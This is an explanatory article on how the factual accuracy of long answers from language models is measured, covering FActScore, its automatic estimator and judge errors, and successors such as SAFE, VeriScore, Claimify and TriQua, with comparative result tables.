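FActScore(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*(*x*)) | *M* responds to *x*]

Here *M*(*x*) is the response of model *M* to the prompt *x*, and E is the average over prompts. Each response counts equally, whether it contains five facts or fifty. A refusal such as "I have no information about this person" is left out of the average, so declining to answer does not lower a model's score.

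Suppose a language model splits the coffee reply into "Coffee is very acidic" and "Coffee has stimulating effects on humans". The same evidence sentence as before supports only the second fact, so the score is 1/2. If the list also included "Coffee has stimulating effects" as a separate fact, the score would be 2/3 for the same reply.

The formula makes three assumptions:

1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
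2. Every fact is equally important.
3. Statements in the source do not conflict or overlap.

None of these holds perfectly, even for biographies. In a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, "ASAP is a TV show" counts as much as the claim that she appeared in it. Wikipedia gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. They advise against using FActScore for nuanced or debatable claims, or with sources that often conflict.

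### What people found in 2023

For the human study, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They balanced the sample across five levels of fame and four world regions, so obscure people probably appear in it more often than in users' typical requests. They prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT relied on what they had learned in training, while PerplexityAI also searched the web.

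InstructGPT split the biographies into atomic facts, and annotators corrected its lists, dividing facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They could search all of English Wikipedia but could not use other sources or their own knowledge. If they could not find a relevant fact in Wikipedia, they had to mark it as not supported.

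Two annotators labelled the same facts for a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements concerned debatable facts, such as "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Fischer's Wikipedia page has the word "inventor" in its title, but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it.

Agreement can be much lower than this. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed on only 73.0%. GPT-5-nano's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%. The fact-checkers may have agreed more often because of their training and instructions. When people agree on only 73% of claims, we cannot use their labels to tell whether a judge model is much more accurate than that.

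The table gives the results of the 2023 study. For each system, the four columns from "Supported" to "No answer" add up to about 100%.

| System | Atomic facts per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | No answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

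The scores above are for systems that are now several generations old. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-4o's factual precision at about 94.5% for biographies of around 100 words. They used an automatic judge and accepted evidence from Google as well as Wikipedia, so part of the difference from the scores above comes from the method.

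PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% surprised Min and colleagues, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would score 100%. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported facts, 13 contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia, often in a small detail. For example, one biography said the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. PerplexityAI's citations did not help to identify such errors, since it gave them for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

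### Irrelevant facts count as failures

ChatGPT's score can be calculated from the other figures in its row. It answered 85.8% of the prompts, so its score is 50.0 / 85.8 = 58.3%. The 85.8% includes the irrelevant facts, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Leaving them out would raise the scores to roughly 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI.

A fact can be irrelevant because it depends on an earlier error or because it is about a different subject. The biography of Ylona Garcia stated that she had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which the annotators marked as not supported. They then marked "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show" as irrelevant, because it no longer had anything to do with her. As an example of the second kind, one response to a request for a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies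 contained sentences of the second kind, compared with about 1% for the other two systems, because PerplexityAI often copied search results about the wrong subject.

An automatic judge that answers only "true" or "false" cannot mark a fact as irrelevant, so it may accept the true but irrelevant fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) criticize FActScore and later metrics for giving credit to supported claims regardless of their relevance. They scored several models with VeriScore, a later metric that also checks single claims. When they removed the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. Automatic scoring can be much more lenient about irrelevant facts than the human study was.

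### Obscure people and later facts

All three systems did worse on more obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web and everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page. A FActScore therefore depends heavily on which people are chosen, so scores from different lists are not comparable.

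Facts near the end of a biography were also less often supported than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that this is because biographies tend to begin with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors may lead to later ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation with GPT-4o. They put an error in the first sentence of each biography, such as giving Harrison Ford's date of birth as July 14, 1943, instead of July 13, 1942, and had the model continue. The later sentences had a precision of 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the correct opening. An unsupported fact made another slightly more likely immediately afterwards, but the effect did not last. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce.

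This result may not apply to the older systems. Unlike Zhao's method, the labelling in the 2023 study also spread errors, because one unsupported fact could make the facts that depended on it fail.

### The automatic estimator

To avoid paying people for every new model, Min and colleagues built an estimator that works as follows:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts, following worked examples in its prompt.
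2. A retrieval model searches the person's Wikipedia page for the five passages most relevant to each fact. A passage has at most 256 tokens.
3. The judge model receives the passages, the fact and the words "True or False?" If its probabilities are available, the estimator compares those of the two answers. Otherwise, it looks for "True" or "False" in the judge's reply.
4. An optional "nonparametric" check hides each token of the fact in turn. A second model, which fills gaps by looking up similar phrases in a collection of text, estimates how likely the hidden token is. The fact passes if the average probability is high enough, with a threshold of 0.3.
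5. If the estimator uses both the judge and the check, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both.

The nonparametric check can catch errors that a judge makes by relying on its own associations. For example, a judge built on the LLaMA language model accepted the unsupported fact "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" even when given passages from Wikipedia, apparently because of the name. The check rejected it based on a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

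The annotators had more information than the estimator. They could search all of Wikipedia, while the estimator uses one page. They also saw the whole sentence that a fact came from and were instructed to use it. Suppose a biography states that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while she was at the Sorbonne. For the annotators, the fact "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" counts as supported only if she was there when she won the prize. The judge is given only the short fact, so it can accept the fact even if she was there at a different time.

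The instructions for overlapping facts differ even more from what the judge does. Suppose a text states that someone won a Grammy in 2013, but the award was an Oscar. Annotators had to mark "He won the Grammy Award" as not supported but "He won the Grammy Award in 2013" as supported, because the second fact adds only the year, which is correct. A judge that reads the second fact alone should reject it, but this rejection would count as an error when compared with the human labels.

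### What "less than 2% error" means

The abstract of the FActScore paper gives the estimator an error rate of less than 2%. This is the difference, in percentage points, between a system's estimated average and its average from the human labels, not the share of facts that the estimator judges wrongly. The table shows the averages that several judges produced. "LLaMA" is the 7-billion-parameter version, trained to follow instructions.

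| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA, passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA, passages and nonparametric check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages and nonparametric check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

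No judge comes within 2 points of the human score for all three systems. LLaMA with the nonparametric check does so for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but is 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages is 0.8 points off for PerplexityAI but 5.1 off for InstructGPT and 6.8 off for ChatGPT. The claimed error of less than 2% therefore requires choosing the best judge for each system after seeing the human labels, which someone evaluating a new model doesn't have.

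An estimator can come close to a system's score and still fail to rank systems correctly. The coin flip is off by 7.5 points for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, closer in both cases than LLaMA with passages, but it cannot rank the systems because it gives them all the same score. LLaMA with passages comes within 0.1 points of PerplexityAI's score but wrongly ranks ChatGPT above PerplexityAI.

Min and colleagues recommend using both of the best judges, LLaMA with the nonparametric check and ChatGPT with passages, and reporting how well their scores correlate. Both ranked the three systems correctly. The researchers then applied them to biographies of 500 other people, written by 12 language models and by humans. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99. Having people label all 6,500 biographies at $4 each would have cost about $26,000.

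The two judges' scores differed widely despite a correlation of 0.99. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with ChatGPT as the judge and 59.9 with LLaMA and the check. ChatGPT scored 71.6 and 60.4, so which of the two models came out ahead depended on the judge. Both judges scored them well above the open models of the time.

The human-written biographies scored much higher than those by any model. Their high score is expected because they came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia should support nearly everything in them.

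### How errors cancel out

A judge can get a system's average right while misjudging many of its facts, because wrongly accepted facts and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out. Suppose that 60 of 100 facts are supported. Judge A's only mistakes are accepting 10 unsupported facts. Its estimate is 70%, which is 10 points too high, although it judged 90 facts correctly. Judge B wrongly accepts 20 facts and wrongly rejects 20 others. Its estimate is the correct 60%, although it judged only 60 facts correctly.

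For this reason, Min and colleagues also measured how well each judge identifies unsupported facts, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the facts marked "not supported" that really are unsupported, and recall is the share of the unsupported facts that the judge finds. In the example, Judge A has an F1 of 0.86 and Judge B has 0.50. The table gives the real judges' F1 in percent. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for generated questions and "True or False?" prompts, because those apparently also covered the supported facts.

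| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Always "not supported" | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA, passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA, passages and nonparametric check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

ChatGPT is the best judge of single facts for all three systems. However, its average scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are less accurate than those from LLaMA with the check, because it mostly errs in one direction, by accepting unsupported facts. LLaMA makes more errors, but on those two systems they largely cancel out.

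The better judge therefore depends on the purpose. The judge with the higher F1 is better for finding false statements in a biography. Even ChatGPT reached an F1 of only 65.8 on PerplexityAI's text, where unsupported facts are rare and often differ from the truth in a small detail. These figures somewhat overstate the full estimator's performance, because the judges received facts that people had corrected.

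A judge whose errors cancel out for one model may be badly wrong about another. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts a share *α* of the unsupported facts and wrongly rejects a share *β* of the supported ones. If a model's true score is *s*, its expected estimate is:

estimate = *s*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *s*)*α*

With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.3, a model with a true score of 40% gets an estimate of 40%, but a model with a true score of 90% gets an estimate of 65%. The estimates still rank the models correctly, but they halve the gap between them. Real judges' error rates also vary from one system to another, but the example shows why tests on the weak models of 2023 do not establish how accurate the estimator is for current ones.

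### Why the judge makes mistakes

Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that ChatGPT had misjudged with passages from Wikipedia:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages contained no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the judge | 17% |
| The fact made sense only in context | 7% |
| The judge was wrong despite having the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

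The main problem was thus finding evidence rather than understanding it, but a better search model would not necessarily help. With LLaMA as the judge, three retrieval systems had nearly the same F1 values on InstructGPT's facts: 78.5, 78.9 and 79.2 (averaged over supported and unsupported facts, as in the earlier comparison). Some facts require reading the whole page. For example, confirming that an actor did not appear in a film requires checking that the film is not mentioned anywhere on the page, which is impossible with only five short passages.

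Newer judge models can process a whole Wikipedia page at once, which should remove part of this problem. This would not help when the evidence is on another page or missing from Wikipedia.

To find out how often a fact lacked support only because Wikipedia omitted it, the researchers searched the web for 30 facts that ChatGPT had written about obscure people and that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three (10%), including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. With so few facts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. The sample covered only people with Wikipedia pages, so the share could be higher for other subjects.

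Min and colleagues also ran a small test on text other than biographies. They asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on natural language processing and used a collection of such papers as the evidence. The estimated score was 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from their own labels. This 7.4-point error is similar to the errors for biographies, but ten prompts are too few to show that the method works in other fields.

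Labels for single facts can also help correct a text. The researchers had ChatGPT edit biographies it had written, sentence by sentence, using passages from Wikipedia. A score for changing the right words rose from 43.9 to 63.5 when the prompt also listed the atomic facts and whether each was true. ChatGPT also became much less likely to leave a faulty sentence unchanged. People supplied these labels, so the gain would probably be smaller with labels from the automatic judge.

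### OpenFActScore: the same method with open models

The original estimator uses InstructGPT to split the text and, in one version, ChatGPT to judge the facts. Both are commercial models that their owner can change or withdraw. The original LLaMA weights are also hard to obtain now. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, therefore rewrote the program so that any model from the Hugging Face library can be used for either step.

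They tested four open models as judges on the human-labelled facts from 2023, with these results:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 did about as well as the original judges, whose errors add up to 11.7 for LLaMA with the nonparametric check and 12.7 for ChatGPT with passages. A coin flip's errors add up to 37.3, so Olmo did worse than chance by this measure, although it ranked the three systems correctly. The paper sometimes gives the wrong direction for an error. For example, it describes Llama 3.1 as overestimating PerplexityAI's score, but its estimate of 62.5 is too low.

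Gemma's scores follow the pattern in the formula above. They are too high for the weakest system and too low for the strongest, which shrinks the gap between them from 29 points to 18.5. Lage and Ostermann did not report F1 on single facts, so it is unclear how many of Gemma's errors cancel out.

Lage and Ostermann tested how well the models split text into facts by using BERTScore to compare each generated fact with the most similar human-corrected fact. Gemma averaged 0.867 and Olmo 0.864. This test cannot detect omissions, because a model that lists only half of the facts can still score highly on the ones it lists. They chose Olmo to split the text, partly because its training data are public, and Gemma to judge the facts.

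OpenFActScore then tested this combination on biographies by ten of the models from the 2023 study. The scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with both sets of original estimates but were lower for every model. ChatGPT scored 46.5, compared with 71.6 and 60.4 from the two original versions, and GPT-4 scored 50.1, compared with 73.1 and 59.9. The judge alone probably does not explain the drop, since Gemma had slightly overestimated ChatGPT's score when given human-corrected facts. Olmo's way of splitting the text may be responsible. OpenFActScore scores can be used to rank models, but they can't be compared directly with published FActScores.

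### SAFE: checking facts with Google

FActScore must be given the Wikipedia page to search. This works for biographies of people who have a page, but *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark of real user requests, points out that such requests do not come with a page and that Wikipedia may not cover them at all. Most of FActScore's successors therefore search the web. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares a new metric of this kind with SAFE, VeriScore, FastFact and VeriFastScore, but not with FActScore.

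Researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe its steps in *VERISCORE*. SAFE first splits a text into facts using FActScore's prompt, with only a short description of the task added. A language model then rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for example by adding the film's title to "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". FActScore can often skip this step because the person whose page it searches is already known, but a search engine cannot find the right film from the words "the film". SAFE then discards facts that are irrelevant to the prompt the text was written to answer, searches Google for the others and judges each one from the results.

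SAFE also adds recall to the final score. With *S* supported facts out of *T*, precision is *P* = *S* / *T*, as in FActScore. Recall is *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in QuestEval. If *K* is 60, a response with 30 supported facts out of 40 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.6. This recall depends only on the number of supported facts, not on whether the response includes the most important ones.

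The relevance check is meant to solve the problem that Amatya and colleagues describe, but it also removes relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's first steps on five texts with 211 claims. The check removed 11% of the claims, and 58% of those removed were relevant. For example, when a user asked about beautifully decorated castles, SAFE discarded the construction dates of the castle the answer recommended. Zhao and colleagues left this check out of their own metric because they had seen no completely irrelevant statements in the texts they examined, but the results for PerplexityAI show that some systems do produce them.

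SAFE's developers tested it on the human labels from the FActScore study. According to the technology news site The Decoder, SAFE agreed with 72% of them. Where SAFE and the annotators disagreed, SAFE was right 76% of the time and the annotators 19%. The site's summary presents this as evidence that SAFE is more accurate than people. SAFE also cost a twentieth as much as the annotators.

That comparison is unfair to the annotators. They had instructions to use only Wikipedia and to mark everything else as not supported, while SAFE could use the whole web. If SAFE found a true fact on another website, the annotators had still followed their instructions correctly by marking it as not supported. The result therefore partly reflects SAFE's access to more sources. The test also covers only biographies, so, as Song and colleagues note, it does not establish how well SAFE works on other subjects.

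Zhao and colleagues made a fairer test with 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access labelled each fact, and the majority decided the final label. The table compares these labels with the results of FActScore, SAFE and Zhao and colleagues' own metric, BAFE. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for facts that the page does not support.

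| Metric | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's advantage over FActScore is large, but agreement of 84.5% is harder to judge because its significance depends on how many of the facts were supported. GPT-4o's biographies had a precision of more than 90% in the same study, and on such texts a judge that accepted every fact would agree with people about nine times out of ten. BAFE's lead over SAFE was also reported by BAFE's own developers. They suggest that SAFE does worse because short search results often lack context and its five searches per fact return many duplicates.

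Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its use of a single Wikipedia page. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this as unsupported because Flaherty's page does not mention it, although the film's own page confirms it.

In that case, searching the rest of Wikipedia would have been enough. *FactAlign* (2024) suggests that this is often true. It replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches across Wikipedia, and the new counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. One method's counts could still be consistently higher than the other's, and the prompts concerned well-defined objects, which Wikipedia covers well. Still, much of SAFE's gain on biographies may come from looking beyond one page rather than from using Google.

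## How splitting a text into claims changes the score

FActScore and the metrics that followed it report the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. That share depends on what counts as one claim. Here is an invented biography with two errors, since Charles Babbage was English and died in London:

> Charles Babbage was a French mathematician. He was born in London in 1791. He designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. He died in Paris in 1871.

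One splitter might keep each sentence whole, while another separates every detail.

| Four claims | Supported | Eight claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a French mathematician | No | Babbage was French | No |
| | | Babbage was a mathematician | Yes |
| Babbage was born in London in 1791 | Yes | Babbage was born in London | Yes |
| | | Babbage was born in 1791 | Yes |
| Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer | Yes | Babbage designed the Analytical Engine | Yes |
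| | | The Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer | Yes |
| Babbage died in Paris in 1871 | No | Babbage died in Paris | No |
| | | Babbage died in 1871 | Yes |
| Score | 2/4 = 50% | Score | 6/8 = 75% |

The same text, checked against the same evidence, can get a different score depending on how it is split into claims. A sentence with one wrong detail out of *k* scores 0 if the judge checks it whole, but (*k* − 1) / *k* if the judge checks each detail separately. Finer splitting therefore tends to raise the score of a text whose errors are single details in otherwise correct sentences. It can lower the score if it splits wholly false sentences into more claims than it splits true sentences into.

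Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The sentence contains one claim about each state, but a splitter could go on to produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

### Six ways of splitting the same biographies

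In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the splitting method changes the score. They split the biographies of 500 people that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study into claims in six different ways, then scored all the results with the same judge, LLaMA with the nonparametric check.

Five of the six methods prompt a language model. The sixth uses a grammatical parser, and a language model then turns the parser's output into sentences. The researchers' own prompt draws on Bertrand Russell's theory that complex facts consist of simple ones. In the prompt's worked examples, each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

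| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | Average FActScore | GPT-4's FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a study of claims in Wikipedia | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 54.8 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 53.3 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 55.9 |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 56.1 |
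| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 51.1 |
| Parser | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 |

Across the five prompts, the average score varied by only 2.3 points, but GPT-4's score varied by 5. The finest prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, yet both gave the same average, so the number of claims alone doesn't determine the score. Finer splitting isolates errors, but it can also remove context that the judge needs, and these effects may have cancelled out.

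The parser produces low scores mostly because it makes mistakes when splitting text into claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state, and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Such errors lower the score of the model that wrote the biography. They also changed the ranking. GPT-4 came first with every prompt but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B.

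The third column of the table shows DecompScore, the researchers' measure of splitting quality. A judge model checks each claim against the sentence it came from rather than against Wikipedia, and DecompScore is the average number of claims per text that pass. Splitters that invent claims, skip details or leave several details in one claim should score lower.

However, DecompScore also rewards repetition. A later paper, *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), took the claims produced by the prompt with the highest DecompScore and filtered out duplicate and uninformative ones. This left only 24.0 of the 43.5 claims per biography.

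The 2024 study of splitting methods recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. Discarding these claims raised the average FActScores by 2.6 to 4.2 points but did not reduce the differences between the prompts' scores. Wanner and colleagues regard the score from the best splitter as the most reliable, but they did not compare the six sets of scores with human labels.

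### Claims that lose their context

A claim such as "he won it in 2015" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is and what he won. SAFE's rewriting step adds these details, but it is expensive. Song and colleagues estimated that the prompt templates alone for SAFE's rewriting and relevance check cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4.

Rewriting also causes a problem, because the added context contains facts of its own. In an example from the DnDScore paper, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The short claim is true, but a judge should reject the longer version because Tarantino was not a director in the 1930s.

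DnDScore gives the judge both versions of each claim and tells it to check only the short one, using the longer one as context. The table shows average scores for the same biographies as before.

| Claim to check | Context given to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Short claim | None | 33.0 |
| Short claim | Original sentence | 41.5 |
| Short claim | Rewritten claim | 46.4 |
| Rewritten claim | None | 46.0 |
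| Claim split from a rewritten sentence | None | 44.6 |
| Claim split from a rewritten sentence | Rewritten sentence | 61.5 |

The same biographies score from 33.0 to 61.5 depending on how the metric handles context, a much wider range than changing the splitting prompt produces.

The researchers also tried a splitter called DnD, which writes the short claims and their rewritten versions in one step. Giving the judge both versions instead of only the short one changed 17.0% of its verdicts, nearly always from false to true. For example, the verdict on "She has appeared in several television series" changed to true when the rewritten version identified "she" as Susan Sarandon. In a rare change from true to false, the judge rejected "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" when the rewritten version identified the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

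These examples suggest that the context helps, but Wanner and colleagues did not measure how often the new verdicts were right. The context comes from the text under test and often repeats the claim, so a weak judge might treat it as evidence. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the judge. In the original FActScore study, that model marked too many facts as supported even when it was given only retrieved passages.

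Metropolitansky and Larson proposed a test of whether missing context affects the verdict. The test adds as much context as possible to each claim, searches separately for evidence on the original and expanded versions, and compares the two verdicts. One of their examples is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a search might find evidence that Smith opposes health care regulations.

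The paper that introduced Claimify tested claims from four splitting methods, with Google as the search engine. The verdicts with and without added context differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. SAFE's separate rewriting step therefore gave no clear advantage over VeriScore, which adds context while extracting the claims. Some of these differences may come from the searches, since two queries can find different pages even when the added context is unimportant.

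### Sentences that cannot be verified

Biographies consist mostly of facts, but ordinary answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. FActScore and SAFE split these into claims too. From texts that included personal stories, SAFE extracted the claims "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". If an answer contains six supported facts, two unsupported ones and two pieces of advice that the judge marks as unsupported, it scores 60% instead of the 75% it would score on its facts alone.

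VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. A language model is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so the model can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. With GPT-4 as the extractor, VeriScore extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies but only 0.03 from creative stories.

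Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. But the comparison's design favoured VeriScore. It left out SAFE's relevance check, the step meant to remove claims not worth checking, and the annotators were told to prefer lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

Claimify filters text more carefully. It first removes the unverifiable parts of each sentence, then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may or may not mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies. If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence. Otherwise, it splits the clarified sentence into claims.

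Metropolitansky and Larson tested the four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to split the text for all four. Annotators had labelled which sentences contained factual claims. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Factual sentences covered | Non-factual sentences skipped | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 89.1 | 99.6 | 2.7 | 92.2 |
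| SAFE | 96.6 | 99.5 | 6.5 | 87.4 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 56.1 |
| Claimify | 99.0 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 87.6 |

SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly every sentence, factual or not. VeriScore avoided this but missed almost a third of the factual sentences and nearly half of the verifiable details. An error in the missed part of a text cannot lower its VeriScore. Claimify struck the best balance, but its developers designed the test. The test also relied on GPT-4o to judge whether claims followed from the text and which details they covered. The researchers checked 80 of its judgements on whether claims followed from the text and disagreed with five.

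Claimify's rule on ambiguity also has a drawback. Claimify discards more sentences from a model that writes vaguely, so that model's score reflects only its clearer statements.

### Qualifiers that get cut off

The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" contains a main statement and two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. If a splitter shortens it to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the claim is harder to judge, because figures that include the overseas departments are higher. VeriScore keeps the qualifiers, but then the whole claim fails if only the year is wrong.

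*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) checks the parts of a claim together but counts them separately. It represents the main statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches each qualifier with a label such as "time". The judge receives all of this at once and marks the parts that are wrong. The score is the fraction of parts that are supported, with repeated parts counted once.

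Suppose a text consists of this sentence and "France is located in Europe", and only the year is wrong. VeriScore would extract two claims and count one as supported, for a score of 50%. TriQua would extract two main statements and two qualifiers and count three of the four as supported, for a score of 75%.

The researchers tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using five language models for the splitting and judging. Its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 points for VeriScore. When TriQua gave no credit for partly correct claims, its error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so counting the parts separately helped.

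TriQua's advantage over VeriScore comes partly from how the test is scored. Each human score is the share of a text's atomic facts that are supported, so a metric that counts small parts should come closer to it than one that counts long claims. The results show that TriQua reproduces FActScore's way of counting better than VeriScore does, but they don't show that this way of counting is better than counting longer claims.

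### Simple and complex sentences

Splitting every sentence wastes effort on simple ones. ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, first lists the entities in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence states a fact about. It checks the whole sentence at once if all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart. Otherwise, it checks each link separately. If it finds no contradiction but some links remain uncertain, it rewrites the uncertain links as claims and searches for new evidence.

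With GPT-4o-mini, this rule reduced the share of sentences needing a second search from 58.6% to 21.4%. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.3%. ElementCheck averaged 21 searches per response, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, ElementCheck was better at telling supported, contradicted and undecided sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy of 57.1% against VeriScore's 51.8%. When the task was only to decide whether a sentence was supported, the two did not differ significantly (73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore).

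Links between entities may not be the best way to choose which sentences to split. The researchers compared several rules that each selected 37% of sentences for detailed checking. The rule based on links gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, while choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random gave 65.1% to 65.7%. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from splitting fewer sentences, regardless of which ones.

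### False texts made of true claims

All these methods combine verdicts on separate parts of a text, so they can miss errors in how the parts fit together, such as merging two people with the same name. For example, a text might state that Michael Jordan won six NBA championships and that he is a professor at Berkeley. The first claim is true of the basketball player and the second of a computer scientist. If the evidence includes pages about both men, each claim passes, even though no single person fits both.

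In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that open models such as Llama-chat write paragraphs that merge facts about different people with the same name, and that FActScore overrates these paragraphs. Their metric, D-FActScore, adapts FActScore to texts about ambiguous names. Four widely used open models scored over 10% lower on it than on FActScore.

After splitting, evidence about the wrong person can also support a claim. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a text describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the verdict would be right but based on irrelevant evidence.

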